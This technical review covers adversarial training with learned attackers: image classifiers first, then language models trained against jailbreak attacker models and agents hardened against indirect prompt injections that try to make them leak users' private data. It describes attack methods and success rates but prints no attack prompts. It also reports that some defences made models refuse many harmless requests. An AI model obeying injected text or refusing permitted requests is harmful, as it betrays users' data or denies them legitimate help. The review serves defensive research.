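No theorem guarantees that gradient training finds a strong attack network, so the evidence must come from experiments. On images, robustness depended heavily on the attack network's inputs. Training against a network that received only the image gave almost no robustness. Training against networks that also received the model's gradient gave about as much robustness as training against PGD, in roughly half the time.

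The designs range from full replacements for PGD to small additions to it. Jiang and colleagues compared an attacker that receives only the image with two that also receive gradients. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, trained a small recurrent network to choose each step of a ten-step attack. Jia, Zhang and colleagues, in *LAS-AT*, kept PGD itself and trained a network to choose its settings. The main designs are these:

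| Attack network | What it receives | How it keeps within the budget | Model gradients per new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive attacker | Image | Output layer limited to ±δ | 0 |
| AdvGAN generator | Image | Penalty on long perturbations | 0 |
| Network with one output part per class | Input and label | Rescaling and clipping | 0 |
| One-step gradient attacker | Image and gradient | Output layer limited to ±δ | 1 |
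| Two-step gradient attacker | Image and gradient, twice | Limited outputs, then clipping | 2 |
| Distributional generators | Image, two gradients and noise | Output limited to ±δ | 2 |
| Recurrent optimiser | Gradient at every step | Clipping after every step | 10 |
| Strategy network | Image | PGD's own projection | One per PGD step |

### Attackers that receive only the image

The naive attacker of Jiang and colleagues is a convolutional network that turns an image into a perturbation of the same size. Its last layer applies tanh, which lies between −1 and 1, and multiplies the result by δ, so the perturbation always stays within an ℓ∞ budget of δ. But tanh only approaches its limits, and its slope shrinks toward zero as it does. At an input of 3, tanh equals 0.995 and its slope is 0.01. Training therefore slows down near ±δ, where the values of the worst perturbation often lie.

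Jiang and colleagues trained this attacker alongside a large CIFAR-10 classifier, with a perturbation budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The classifier got 94.53% of unaltered test images right, but only 0.01% under a 20-step PGD attack. Its accuracy on unaltered images is close to that of ordinary training, which suggests the attacker had little effect. They say that training was severely unstable without gradient information.

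The missing label may have contributed, but probably not much. Most CIFAR-10 images have an obvious class, so a large attack network could infer the label from the image. Learning where the current classifier is weak is harder, because the attack network gets that information only through its own training, and the information goes out of date every time the classifier is updated.

Xiao and colleagues introduced AdvGAN in 2018 to attack existing models. Its generator also receives only the image. A second network, the discriminator, tries to tell perturbed images from originals, which pushes the generator towards perturbations that look natural. AdvGAN placed first in a public contest to attack a robust MNIST model without access to its weights, although the model still classified 92.76% of the perturbed digits correctly. According to Jiang and colleagues, training against this kind of generator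 makes a model robust only to simple attacks, such as FGSM, on simple data, such as MNIST.

### Is AdvGAN a special case of the theory?

Haldar and Song say that AdvGAN is a special case of their framework, and that their theorems help explain its success. AdvGAN's generator G maximises

L(f(x + G(x)), y) − c₁ · (discriminator term) − c₂ · max(0, ‖G(x)‖ − δ)

on average over the data. The last term fits the theory well. It charges c₂ for each unit of length beyond the budget. Suppose that lengthening a perturbation by one unit never raises the rest of the objective by more than K. If c₂ is larger than K, shortening any perturbation that exceeds the budget improves the total, so the best generator respects the budget exactly. With a smaller c₂ it might not.

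The discriminator term does not fit. Let p be the distribution of original images and q that of perturbed ones. Against a fixed generator, the best discriminator gives each image the probability p/(p + q) of being an original. Putting this into the usual discriminator objective gives

−ln 4 + 2 · JS(p, q)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical and at most ln 2. This term depends on where the attack sends all the images, not just the one in question.

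Suppose the data consist of the points 0 and 1, equally likely. An attack that swaps them leaves the distribution unchanged, so the divergence is zero. If the attack moves 0 to 1 and leaves 1 alone, all the perturbed data are at 1 and the discriminator term rises by 0.43. The effect of moving 0 on this term therefore depends on what the attack does to 1. Haldar and Song's ideal attack requires a fixed loss for each input that it can maximise separately, which AdvGAN's objective does not provide.

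If the discriminator is held fixed, its term in the generator's loss depends only on the individual perturbed image, so the best generator solves a separate problem for each input. If the discriminator is also smooth enough, the approximation theory can apply to that generator. But the discriminator then adapts, which changes the problem.

Haldar and Song also equate their game with AdvGAN's "dynamic distillation", a method for attacking a model whose weights are hidden. Both procedures alternate between training a generator and training another model. In dynamic distillation, that other model is a copy that learns to imitate the hidden model's outputs on perturbed images, including its mistakes, whereas a model in adversarial training learns to avoid mistakes.

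### Adding the label: Haldar and Song's experiments

In Haldar and Song's classification network, the output part for each class gives a direction for the perturbation, and another part gives a number between 0 and 1 that sets its size.

For an ℓ∞ budget in two dimensions, the network rescales the proposed direction to a length of √2 · δ, clips both coordinates to ±δ and multiplies by the size factor. The result always stays within the budget, but the corners of the box are hard to reach. With δ = 0.2, a direction of exactly 45 degrees gives (0.2, 0.2) after clipping, while 40 degrees gives (0.2, 0.18). The size factor comes from a sigmoid function, which is always below 1, so the perturbation falls slightly short of the corner even when the direction is exact. Rescaling to a greater length before clipping would remove the need for such a precise direction.

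They tested the method on four artificial data sets of points in the plane, named circles, moons, streaks and polynomials, with δ = 0.2 under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. They trained both networks together with Algorithm 1 and, for comparison, trained a second classifier of the same design against PGD. Their PGD attack takes 50 steps of size 0.01 from each of 10 starting points and keeps the result with the highest loss.

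In the plots, the learned perturbations pointed in the directions the theory predicts. Under an ℓ∞ budget, they pointed almost entirely along the diagonals, towards the corners of the box. On the circles data, training with an ℓ2 budget kept the class boundary round, while training with an ℓ∞ budget made it square.

Haldar and Song report how often each attack caused errors on test data as curves. They describe the outcome as follows:

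| Data set | Attack network compared with PGD | Model trained against the network, compared with the PGD-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Circles | Weaker | More robust to all the attacks |
| Streaks | Weaker | More robust to all the attacks |
| Moons | Comparable | Slightly less robust |
| Polynomials | Not described | More robust to FGSM, slightly less to PGD |

Oddly, the weaker attack produced the more robust model on circles and streaks. One likely reason is that the PGD baseline stops perturbing a point as soon as the model misclassifies it, which is enough to count errors but does not maximise the loss. In a two-class problem, PGD may stop when the correct class has a probability just under 0.5, where the loss is about 0.69. If it continued until the probability was 0.1, the loss would be 2.30. Haldar and Song mention this difference when they discuss the results.

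The early stop also affects their comparison of losses. Under each attack, the model trained against the network had a test loss similar to or lower than the PGD-trained model's. But the PGD-trained model may have learned from perturbations that barely crossed the decision boundary, and the PGD test understates both models' robust loss.

Haldar and Song compared the two attacks only with each other, but they could also have closely estimated the attack gap for each. Each input has only two dimensions, so under an ℓ∞ budget, a grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 1,681 points in the permitted square around an input. Computing the loss at all of them would have given a close estimate of the true maximum.

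They also tried two regression tasks, predicting Boston house prices and diabetes progression, with ℓ2 budgets. Here the attack network received only the inputs. The model's test loss approached that of the PGD-trained baseline over 400 rounds. They report that the attack network did more damage than PGD at larger budgets. PGD must therefore have missed the true maximum in those cases, despite its 10 starting points.

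In classification on the circles data, a budget of 0.25 or more lets points cross the true boundary between the classes, so no model can classify every attacked point correctly. Even at 0.2, ℓ∞ training distorted the model's boundary. Haldar and Song corrected the distortion by giving unaltered points 30% of the weight in the loss. They call it robust overfitting, although that term usually means a loss of robustness on new data late in training.

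These experiments show that a small attack network can learn useful perturbations when the input has few dimensions. They don't include images, whose high dimension makes the approximation problem hard. They also don't include running times, so the claim that the method saves computation is based only on counting gradients.

### Adding the gradient

An attack network has a much easier function to learn if it receives the model's gradient as input. To imitate FGSM, for example, it only needs to apply a narrow ramp to each gradient coordinate. The attack jumps where the gradient changes sign, and the network does not have to learn where that happens.

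The gradient also keeps the attack up to date when the model changes. In the earlier example, where an update changed a linear model from 0.01x to −0.01x, an attack network that receives only x would need retraining. A network that computes the sign of the gradient would reverse its output immediately, because the gradient at x = 0.3 changes from about −0.02 to 0.02. The gradient also depends on the label, so it supplies information that the naive attacker lacked.

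The idea dates back at least to 2017, when Lee, Han and Lee trained a classifier against a generator that received the gradient for each image. Jiang and colleagues' one-step attacker receives the image and its gradient. Their two-step attacker applies the same network twice, recomputing the gradient after the first perturbation, and clips the final result. Their results on CIFAR-10 were these, with times for one pass over the training data:

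| Attack used in training | Unaltered images | 20-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 107 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – | 1,311 |
| Naive attacker | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – | 294 |
| One-step gradient attacker | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.50% | 618 |
| Two-step gradient attacker | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% | 805 |

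Training with the naive attacker took 1,017 seconds less than PGD training. The one-step attacker saved about two-thirds as much time, and the two-step attacker about half as much. Their extra training time was worthwhile because training with the naive attacker did not make the model robust.

The comparison with PGD is less reliable because the PGD accuracies come from Mądry and colleagues' published model, which Jiang and colleagues did not retrain. They measured the PGD time themselves. They did train their own PGD baseline on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. Its accuracy under 100-step PGD was 22.06%, well below the 26.69% of the model trained against the one-step attacker and the 29.75% of the model trained against the two-step attacker.

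Jiang and colleagues also tested each trained attacker against the classifier it was trained with. Under the one-step attacker, the classifier's accuracy was 49.68%, two points higher than under 100-step PGD. For the two-step attacker, the gap was only 0.6 points, so a second gradient made the network's attack nearly as strong as a much longer search.

The attack network's design also affects robustness. A smaller network reduced the time per pass from about 620 to 480 seconds. In the one-step version, the model trained against it had 53.02% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly higher than with the larger network, but only 42.72% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, a drop of almost 11 points that testing with PGD alone would have missed.

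The later paper *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* reports that its team could not reproduce the published results with the published settings. With the team's own settings, training against the gradient attacker gave 48.55% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 47.14% under 100-step PGD, compared with 50.03% and 49.40% for PGD training. The gradient attacker was still far better than the naive one.

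### A learned optimiser with 120 weights

Xiong and Hsieh make more use of gradients. Their network computes each coordinate's step separately, using that coordinate's current gradient and ten numbers that summarise the earlier steps. It uses the same 120 weights for every pixel of every image. The algorithm takes ten steps and clips the image back into the perturbation budget after each one.

The attack network has no constant terms, because a constant would keep pushing the perturbation away from a maximum after it had reached one. The network was trained on the loss after every step, with later steps weighted more heavily, so that the attack makes progress early.

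For each model they trained, the learned optimiser reached a higher loss than PGD within ten steps, especially in the first few. With 40 steps, it reduced a PGD-trained model to 40.70% accuracy, about the same as PGD with 100 steps (40.75%). Training against it also helped slightly. These are the CIFAR-10 results for two classifiers, a 16-layer network called VGG-16 and a larger Wide ResNet:

| Classifier and training attack | Unaltered images | 10-step PGD | 100-step PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
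|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, PGD | 81.11% | 42.32% | 40.75% | 42.26% |
| VGG-16, learned optimiser | 81.22% | 44.98% | 42.89% | 43.67% |
| Wide ResNet, PGD | 86.28% | 46.64% | 45.13% | 46.64% |
| Wide ResNet, learned optimiser | 85.92% | 47.62% | 45.98% | 47.26% |

Training with this method is slower than with PGD because it needs the same ten gradients and must also update the optimiser through all ten steps. For VGG-16, a pass over the data took 269 seconds, compared with 122 for PGD. A PGD baseline given the same computing time might have closed part of the gap of one or two points.

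Xiong and Hsieh also tested larger photographs, from a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes. They adapted an ordinary classifier for two passes over the data with a budget of 0.005 and tested it at 0.025. Its worst accuracy was 6.04%, compared with 4.88% for a model trained with PGD. Neither model was robust at that budget, so the result is weak evidence of how the method scales.

### Adding random noise

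To keep the model from adapting to a single perturbation per image, *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* trains against a whole distribution of them. In its explicit version, each coordinate of the perturbation is

λ = δ · tanh(m + s·r)

where r is a random draw from a normal distribution, and m and s set the centre and spread. The tanh keeps every draw within the budget.

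An attacker that maximised only the average loss would put all its probability on a single worst-case perturbation. To prevent this, the method adds a bonus of 0.01 times the entropy, a measure of the distribution's spread. The formula as written sums entropy over coordinates, so doubling the width of a uniform distribution in all 3,072 coordinates would raise the bonus by about 21, far more than a typical cross-entropy loss. The attacks in the experiments were still strong, so the code presumably averages over coordinates instead.

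The slowest version fits m and s separately for each image. Two faster versions train a generator network. One generator outputs m and s, and the other receives 64 random numbers and outputs a perturbation directly. Both also receive the image, the gradient at that image, and the gradient at the image that FGSM produces.

The team trained its own PGD baseline, with seven steps, on the same Wide ResNet. The last column shows its version of Jiang and colleagues' attacker, which uses the same generator design but produces a single perturbation:

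| CIFAR-10 test | PGD | Separate distributions | Generator of m and s | Generator with noise input | Single perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.91% | 86.89% | 87.82% | 88.00% | 88.15% |
| FGSM | 58.30% | 60.41% | 62.42% | 64.89% | 65.50% |
| 20-step PGD | 50.03% | 52.18% | 51.95% | 52.28% | 48.55% |
| 100-step PGD | 49.40% | 51.69% | 51.26% | 51.23% | 47.14% |
| PGD with momentum | 51.40% | 53.27% | 52.99% | 52.64% | 49.03% |
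| Carlini–Wagner | 50.23% | 52.49% | 51.75% | 52.65% | 49.22% |
| Attack on internal features | 50.46% | 52.38% | 52.04% | 51.89% | – |
| Worst of all attacks for each image | 48.26% | 50.56% | 50.04% | 49.81% | – |
| Training time relative to PGD | 1 | About 5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | – |

The generators kept most of the gain from separate distributions and took about a tenth of the time. Judging by the last column, randomness seems to have been important. The single-perturbation model did best under FGSM and worst under every stronger attack, as one would expect of a model that has adapted to one predictable perturbation. The noise-input generator had more freedom than the simpler one but showed no clear benefit over it.

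The team also froze five trained models and trained new generators to attack each one. Against the PGD-trained model, the generators were almost as strong as 20-step PGD. The two kinds of generator left 50.46% and 50.36% accuracy, compared with 50.03% for PGD. They were weaker against an ordinary model, leaving more than 9% accuracy where PGD left 0%. The loss surface of an ordinary model curves much more sharply, which may make its ideal attack harder to learn.

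### Networks that only choose PGD's settings

*LAS-AT* still uses PGD to search for perturbations, but a strategy network selects the step size, the number of steps and the largest permitted perturbation for each image from lists of options. PGD projects its perturbation to within the selected limit, which can differ from the δ used in testing.

One can't differentiate through a choice between, say, 10 and 20 steps. Jia and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that samples a choice, measures how well it worked and makes successful choices more likely.

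The strategy network is also rewarded partly for improving the model it attacks. One part of its reward is the loss that its perturbations cause. To compute the rest, the algorithm takes one trial training step on the perturbed images and measures the updated model's loss on unaltered images and under a standard ten-step PGD attack. The reward is higher when those two losses are low, so the network is trained to find perturbations that are useful for training, which may differ from those that cause the highest loss.

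On CIFAR-10, an 18-layer classifier trained with ordinary PGD for 261 minutes had an accuracy of 82.56% on unaltered images and 53.15% under ten-step PGD. The most robust classifier trained with the strategy network had a robust accuracy of 54.29%, about one point higher, and 82.3% on unaltered images, but its training took 365 minutes, 40% longer. When the strategy network was updated most often, training took 1,378 minutes and robust accuracy was only 53.71%.

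### Testing with independent attacks

A model can withstand the attack used to train it and still fail under others, as in catastrophic overfitting. In the distributional training experiments, a model trained with a form of FGSM had 79.86% accuracy under FGSM and 0.12% under 20-step PGD.

Accuracy under PGD can also overstate a model's robustness. The same paper tested feature scattering, a defence that alters images by changing the network's internal features. The model kept 70.85% accuracy under 20-step PGD but only 37.45% under an attack aimed at those features. Jiang and colleagues combined their one-step attacker with a related method and reported 79.20% under 100-step PGD, far above their other results. They tested that model only with PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks, so this score may overstate its robustness too.

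AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, became the standard answer to this problem. It combines four attacks:

- a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy and sets its own step sizes
- a second version that lowers the correct class's score relative to the others
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision
- Square, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help

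An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. Square uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it, and none of the attacks needs tuning for a particular defence. Combining attacks lowers the measured accuracy even when each is strong. For the PGD-trained model in the table above, accuracy was 49.40% under the most damaging single attack and 48.26% under the worst attack for each image. AutoAttack can miss a successful perturbation, so its score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

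The CIFAR-10 scores given here for attack networks do not come from AutoAttack, though the teams ran other checks. Jiang and colleagues found that 100,000 random perturbations per image reduced accuracy far less than PGD did, and that attacks made on other models were weaker than direct ones. The distributional models were more accurate under SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, than under direct gradient attacks. These results make severe gradient masking unlikely, but they don't show what the AutoAttack scores would be.

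### How large are the gains?

The gains from attack networks are small compared with the differences between PGD baselines. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* reports accuracies under 20-step PGD for three CIFAR-10 models trained with nominally the same method, PGD, and they span almost nine points. Mądry and colleagues' released model scored 45.88%, the paper's own baseline 50.03%, and a larger network with early stopping and better regularisation 54.52%.

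The advantage of learning the attack also shrinks against a stronger baseline. Under 100-step PGD, the two distributional generators beat the team's first baseline by 1.9 and 1.8 points. With the larger network and improved settings for all methods, they beat PGD training by only 0.4 and 0.2 points. Each of these accuracies, measured on 10,000 test images, has a sampling error of about 0.5 points. Differences this small could easily be chance, so the evidence for the gain in robustness is weaker than the evidence for the saving in time.

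Even that saving depends on which method the attacker is compared with. The free adversarial training described earlier roughly matched PGD training in about the time of ordinary training, while Jiang and colleagues' one-step attacker took nearly six times as long as ordinary training per pass over the data. The experiments used different networks and settings, but they suggest that reusing perturbations can take less time than learning to produce them.

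All these scores are now well below the best. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, has since 2023 included CIFAR-10 models that score above 70% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The first of them was trained against multi-step gradient attacks, using a much larger network and millions of synthetic images.

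## Are learned attackers used to train language models?

Academic groups and OpenAI have trained language models against a second language model that writes the attacks. The resulting models resist many attacks that were not used in training. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from learning the attack, because simpler ways of producing attacks also work well.

### What changes when the input is text

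A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't change a token by 0.01, so PGD can't take small steps. There is also no natural norm for the budget, because adding the word "not" changes a single token and reverses an instruction, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact.

The set of permitted inputs depends on the attacker's situation. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt to get harmful output from the model. The training methods below start from a seed request and let the attacker reword it as long as the meaning stays the same. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in an email or web page that the model reads while working for the user. This attacker can write anything in the planted text but can't change the user's request.

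Attacks on language models also need a different measure of success. Either a judge, usually another language model, decides whether a response is harmful, or a program checks whether the target model carried out the attacker's task. The attack network is a language model too. Because it receives a score for each complete text instead of a gradient, it is usually trained by reinforcement learning, like the network that chose PGD's settings.

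### The two-player objective

Liu, Jiang and colleagues wrote the contest as a zero-sum game in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025):

min over A of max over D of E[ r(x, y) ]

The attacker A writes a prompt x, the defender D writes a response y, and the reward r is higher for safer and more useful responses. The defender therefore moves second, whereas in the robust loss the attacker does. The order can matter for a network of limited capacity, but it makes no difference for unrestricted policies, because a single unrestricted defender can give the best response to every prompt.

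Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), give each side its own reward and a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

attacker: max over ρ of E[ R_att(s, x, y) ] − β · KL(ρ, ρ_ref)

defender: max over π of E[ R_def(s, x, y) ] − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here s is the seed request, ρ and π are the two models, and ρ_ref and π_ref are their reference versions from before this training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's distribution of texts has moved from that of its reference version. The penalty keeps the attacks readable, so it acts as a soft budget. For a fixed defender, the best attacker has a formula:

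ρ\*(x) is proportional to ρ_ref(x) · exp( R(x)/β )

where R(x) is the average reward for sending x. Suppose that a successful attack earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and β = 0.1. If the untrained attacker succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the best attacker succeeds 96% of the time. If the untrained attacker succeeds once in a million attempts, the best one succeeds only 2% of the time. The defender therefore sees few attacks of a kind that the original model would almost never write, however harmful they are.

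### One model in both roles

In Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, a single model plays both attacker and defender and learns from the results of both roles. Half of the seed requests are harmful and half are harmless. The attacker rewords some harmful requests to look innocent and some harmless ones to look dangerous. Without the harmless requests, the defender could win by refusing everything.

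Liu and colleagues prove that at an equilibrium the defender responds safely to every prompt. If one prompt drew an unsafe response, with a reward of −1, an attacker could send that prompt every time and keep the defender's average reward at −1. A defender that refused everything would get at least 0, so the original defender could do better by switching, and the two would not be at an equilibrium.

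The proof assumes that the response to each prompt is fixed, but a language model normally draws its responses at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which the best possible reward is 0, and the defender earns that reward. The defender responds to some other prompt with a good answer (reward 1) 60% of the time and an unsafe one (reward −1) 40% of the time. The average reward there is 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch. This is an equilibrium, even though the defender is often unsafe on a prompt the attacker never sends. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

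Their experiments compared self-play with training the defender on a fixed set of attacks. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion weights, on four collections of adversarial prompts. Both trained versions also practised ordinary answers to preserve their usefulness:

| Further training | WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | HarmBench | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 21.7% |
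| Fixed attacks | 50.5% | 12.2% | 8.4% | 10.4% |
| Self-play | 37.2% | 8.0% | 6.4% | 10.6% |

Self-play was clearly better on WildJailbreak but no better on DAN. Attacks that adapt to the model's responses still worked quite often. The success rate of PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises one prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%, but the success rate of an attack spread over several turns of conversation fell only from 76% to 66%.

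Training both sides together also kept the attacks varied. When the attacker trained against a frozen defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### Separate attacker and defender

Paulus and colleagues object to sharing one set of weights between attacker and defender, because a model that will write harmful attacks on request is unsafe. They also reject the zero-sum reward, because an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. Their attacker is instead trained to make the defender comply with harmful requests and refuse harmless ones.

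They then removed parts of the method one at a time. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores responses singly instead of comparing two | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Latest weights, not a running average, generate the training texts | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

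Training the attacker to succeed halved the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but made little difference on HarmBench. Weight averaging and the choice of judge mattered more on all three tests.

The trained attacker is a useful but insufficient test. With ten attempts per request, it succeeded on 55.6% of HarmBench requests against the original model and 11.3% against the adversarially trained model. GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to choose tokens and often produces unreadable strings, still succeeded on 25.3% against the adversarially trained model. Paulus and colleagues left such strings out of training because a separate filter can detect them.

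The training that made the two models more robust also made them comply with fewer harmless requests, especially Llama-3.1-8B. Its compliance rate on the harmless requests in WildJailbreak fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, while Qwen's fell from 100% to 94.4%.

They also tested the Qwen2.5-7B model that Liu and colleagues released, and measured a WildJailbreak success rate of 41.1%, far above the 8.5% for their own model. But they allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 graphics processors, while Liu and colleagues' runs typically took two to four hours on four, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate weights or different rewards.

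Paulus and colleagues argue that their game has exactly one equilibrium if each side can assign any probabilities to texts. The KL penalties give each side a unique best policy, and the defender's best response to a prompt does not depend on how often the attacker sends it. However, their argument lets the response depend on the seed request, which the defender never sees. If two seeds that call for different responses can lead to the same prompt, the best response depends on how often the attacker rewords each seed into that prompt. This should be rare, because rewording must preserve the seed's meaning.

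### Agents that read untrusted text

An agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending email. Google DeepMind studied injections that make Gemini agents send a user's private data to an attacker. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the ideal injection as the single text with the highest average success over unknown user requests and private data. This is the function attack from earlier with Λ restricted to constants, because the attacker must write the text before seeing the request. An attacker who could tailor the text to each user would do at least as well.

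The team used prompted models and search methods, not a trained attack network, to find injections. They then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with safe responses. The success rate of one set of injections built against Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%. But when TAP, which explores a branching tree of rewordings, searched for new injections against Gemini 2.5, it succeeded in 53.6% of tests that used email and 94.6% of those that used a calendar. The corresponding rates for Gemini 2.0 were 99.8% and 100%. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues note that they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only on the old injections.

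OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained with reinforcement learning to attack its browser agent. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's reasoning (which outside attackers don't see) and actions, and revise the text before committing to it. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the best attacker, prioritizing attacks that still succeed, and it had released one such version to all users by December 2025. The company gives no success rates from before or after this training, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

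Misleading information can do harm even when it contains no instructions. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a design for Baidu's search engine that includes adversarial training for the model that answers questions from retrieved documents. An attacker model writes misleading documents, and the answering model trains to answer correctly despite them. The permitted set consists of documents added to the search results, and the loss measures errors in the answer.

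### A more successful attacker can be a worse trainer

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two existing reinforcement-learning attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Each attacker trained against a frozen agent, and the agent then trained on the successful injections. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the training tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. But after reinforcement learning on PISmith's injections, the agent failed 47.5% of the test tasks under the strongest of three new attacks, compared with 27.5% after training on RL-Hammer's.

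PISmith's injections produced a less robust agent than RL-Hammer's did in three of four such comparisons. But there were only 40 test tasks, and two of those three differences were just one task and two tasks.

He and colleagues suspect that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies. This could widen the attack gap during training. Suppose an agent has ten weaknesses, any one of which lets an attack succeed. An attacker that always exploits the same weakness never fails, so its attack gap is 0. Once training removes that weakness, this attacker never succeeds while the best attack always does, so the gap is 1. When the loss only records success or failure, every successful attack achieves the maximum loss, so an attacker trained against a frozen target gains nothing by finding a second weakness.

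Their remedy is to reward the attacker for successful attacks that known strategies do not explain. A language model describes how each successful injection works, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring strategies, which it rebuilds during training. Training the agent on injections from this attacker reduced its failure rate under the strongest new attack to 20.0%. This attacker also produced the lowest failure rate of the three in the other settings, although the attackers' collections of injections differed in size as well as variety.

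The complete method also changes how the agent trains. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, the method cut the success rate of the strongest search attack from 70% to 5%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 93.8% to 92.8%.

### Searching again for each example

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did not train an attacker in *SecPO* because they judged that updating one alongside the defender would take too much computation for almost anyone outside the largest laboratories. Instead, a commercial language model proposes eight injections for each training example, a judge scores the results, and the process repeats 30 times. For 19,157 examples, that is about 4.6 million attempts. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 processors, or 288 processor-hours, not counting the computation used by the commercial models. Liu and colleagues' self-play runs took roughly 8 to 16 processor-hours,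 so a learned attacker need not require more computation, at least for single prompts.

The search also produced a fixed set of injections, which Chen and colleagues reused to train Qwen3.6-27B. They compared their models with versions trained by an earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, which uses simple fixed attacks. None of the test attacks appeared in training, and PISmith trained a new attacker against each model:

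| Test attack | Llama, earlier method | Llama, new search | Qwen, earlier method | Qwen, reused injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, 800 attempts | 89.1% | 12.3% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| TAP, 800 attempts | 84.6% | 12.2% | 90.1% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, 10 attempts | 95.1% | 7.0% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

Part of the improvement comes from a new training loss, which pulls the model towards the response the original model would give without the injection. Still, the Qwen results suggest that an attack may not need constant updating. Training on injections found against a smaller model protected a larger one about as well as training on fresh injections protected the smaller model.

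*CoDeL* (2026) falls between the two approaches. It alternates between training the defender and searching for injections, with a separate search tree for each training task.

Another option is to perturb the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. These numbers vary continuously, so gradient steps within a norm budget work again. Latent adversarial training uses such perturbations and computes new ones for each batch, so it is closer to PGD than to an amortised attack. But a perturbed representation may not correspond to any text, and a real prompt may move the representation further than the budget allows.

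The results so far are mixed. In tests by Liu and colleagues, latent adversarial training almost eliminated harmful responses, but it reduced compliance with harmless requests from 92.4% to 0.4% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 94.8% to 55.2% on Qwen2.5-7B. Self-play kept compliance at about 95% or higher on both models. These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and other settings might give a better balance. Chen and colleagues found that perturbing only the input representations was ineffective against injections.

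### Which results transfer to text

The attack-gap bound holds unchanged once the loss and the set of permitted texts are fixed. A length limit makes the number of texts finite (about 10^255 for texts of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 128,000), so a worst text always exists. The ideal attack is therefore a function of the input, and the earlier measurability problems disappear.

The bound applies only to the loss the judge computes. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 responses by hand and found that a standard test, which looks for a particular word, had wrongly counted 67 of them as successful attacks. An attacker trained with a faulty judge may learn to exploit the judge's errors. If the attacker has its own objective, as in Paulus and colleagues' game, the attack gap also includes failures that its objective doesn't reward, such as gibberish.

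Danskin's theorem also holds for a finite set of attacks if the loss varies smoothly with the weights, as the probability of a harmful response does. The bounds on gradient error for a near-worst attack do not apply to such a set, because they assume the loss is concave in a continuous perturbation.

The Hölder approximation theorem is not useful for text. The set of possible inputs is finite and has Minkowski dimension zero, so by the theorem, a fixed number of weights would be enough for any accuracy. That is true only because a large enough network could store a separate attack for every input. The theorem's error measure is also unsuitable, since an attack numerically close to the best one may be a different text with no effect.

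Haldar and Song's sample-size theorem assumes that small changes in the attack cause small changes in the loss, but changing a single token can turn a failed attack into a successful one. A cruder bound avoids this assumption and is based on the number of possible models. For a loss between 0 and 1 and a model with four billion 16-bit weights, it requires about two trillion independent examples to guarantee that the average loss on the sample is within 0.1 of the true average for every setting of the weights. The largest collection in He and colleagues' experiments with Qwen3-4B, a model of about that size, has 8,299 injections.
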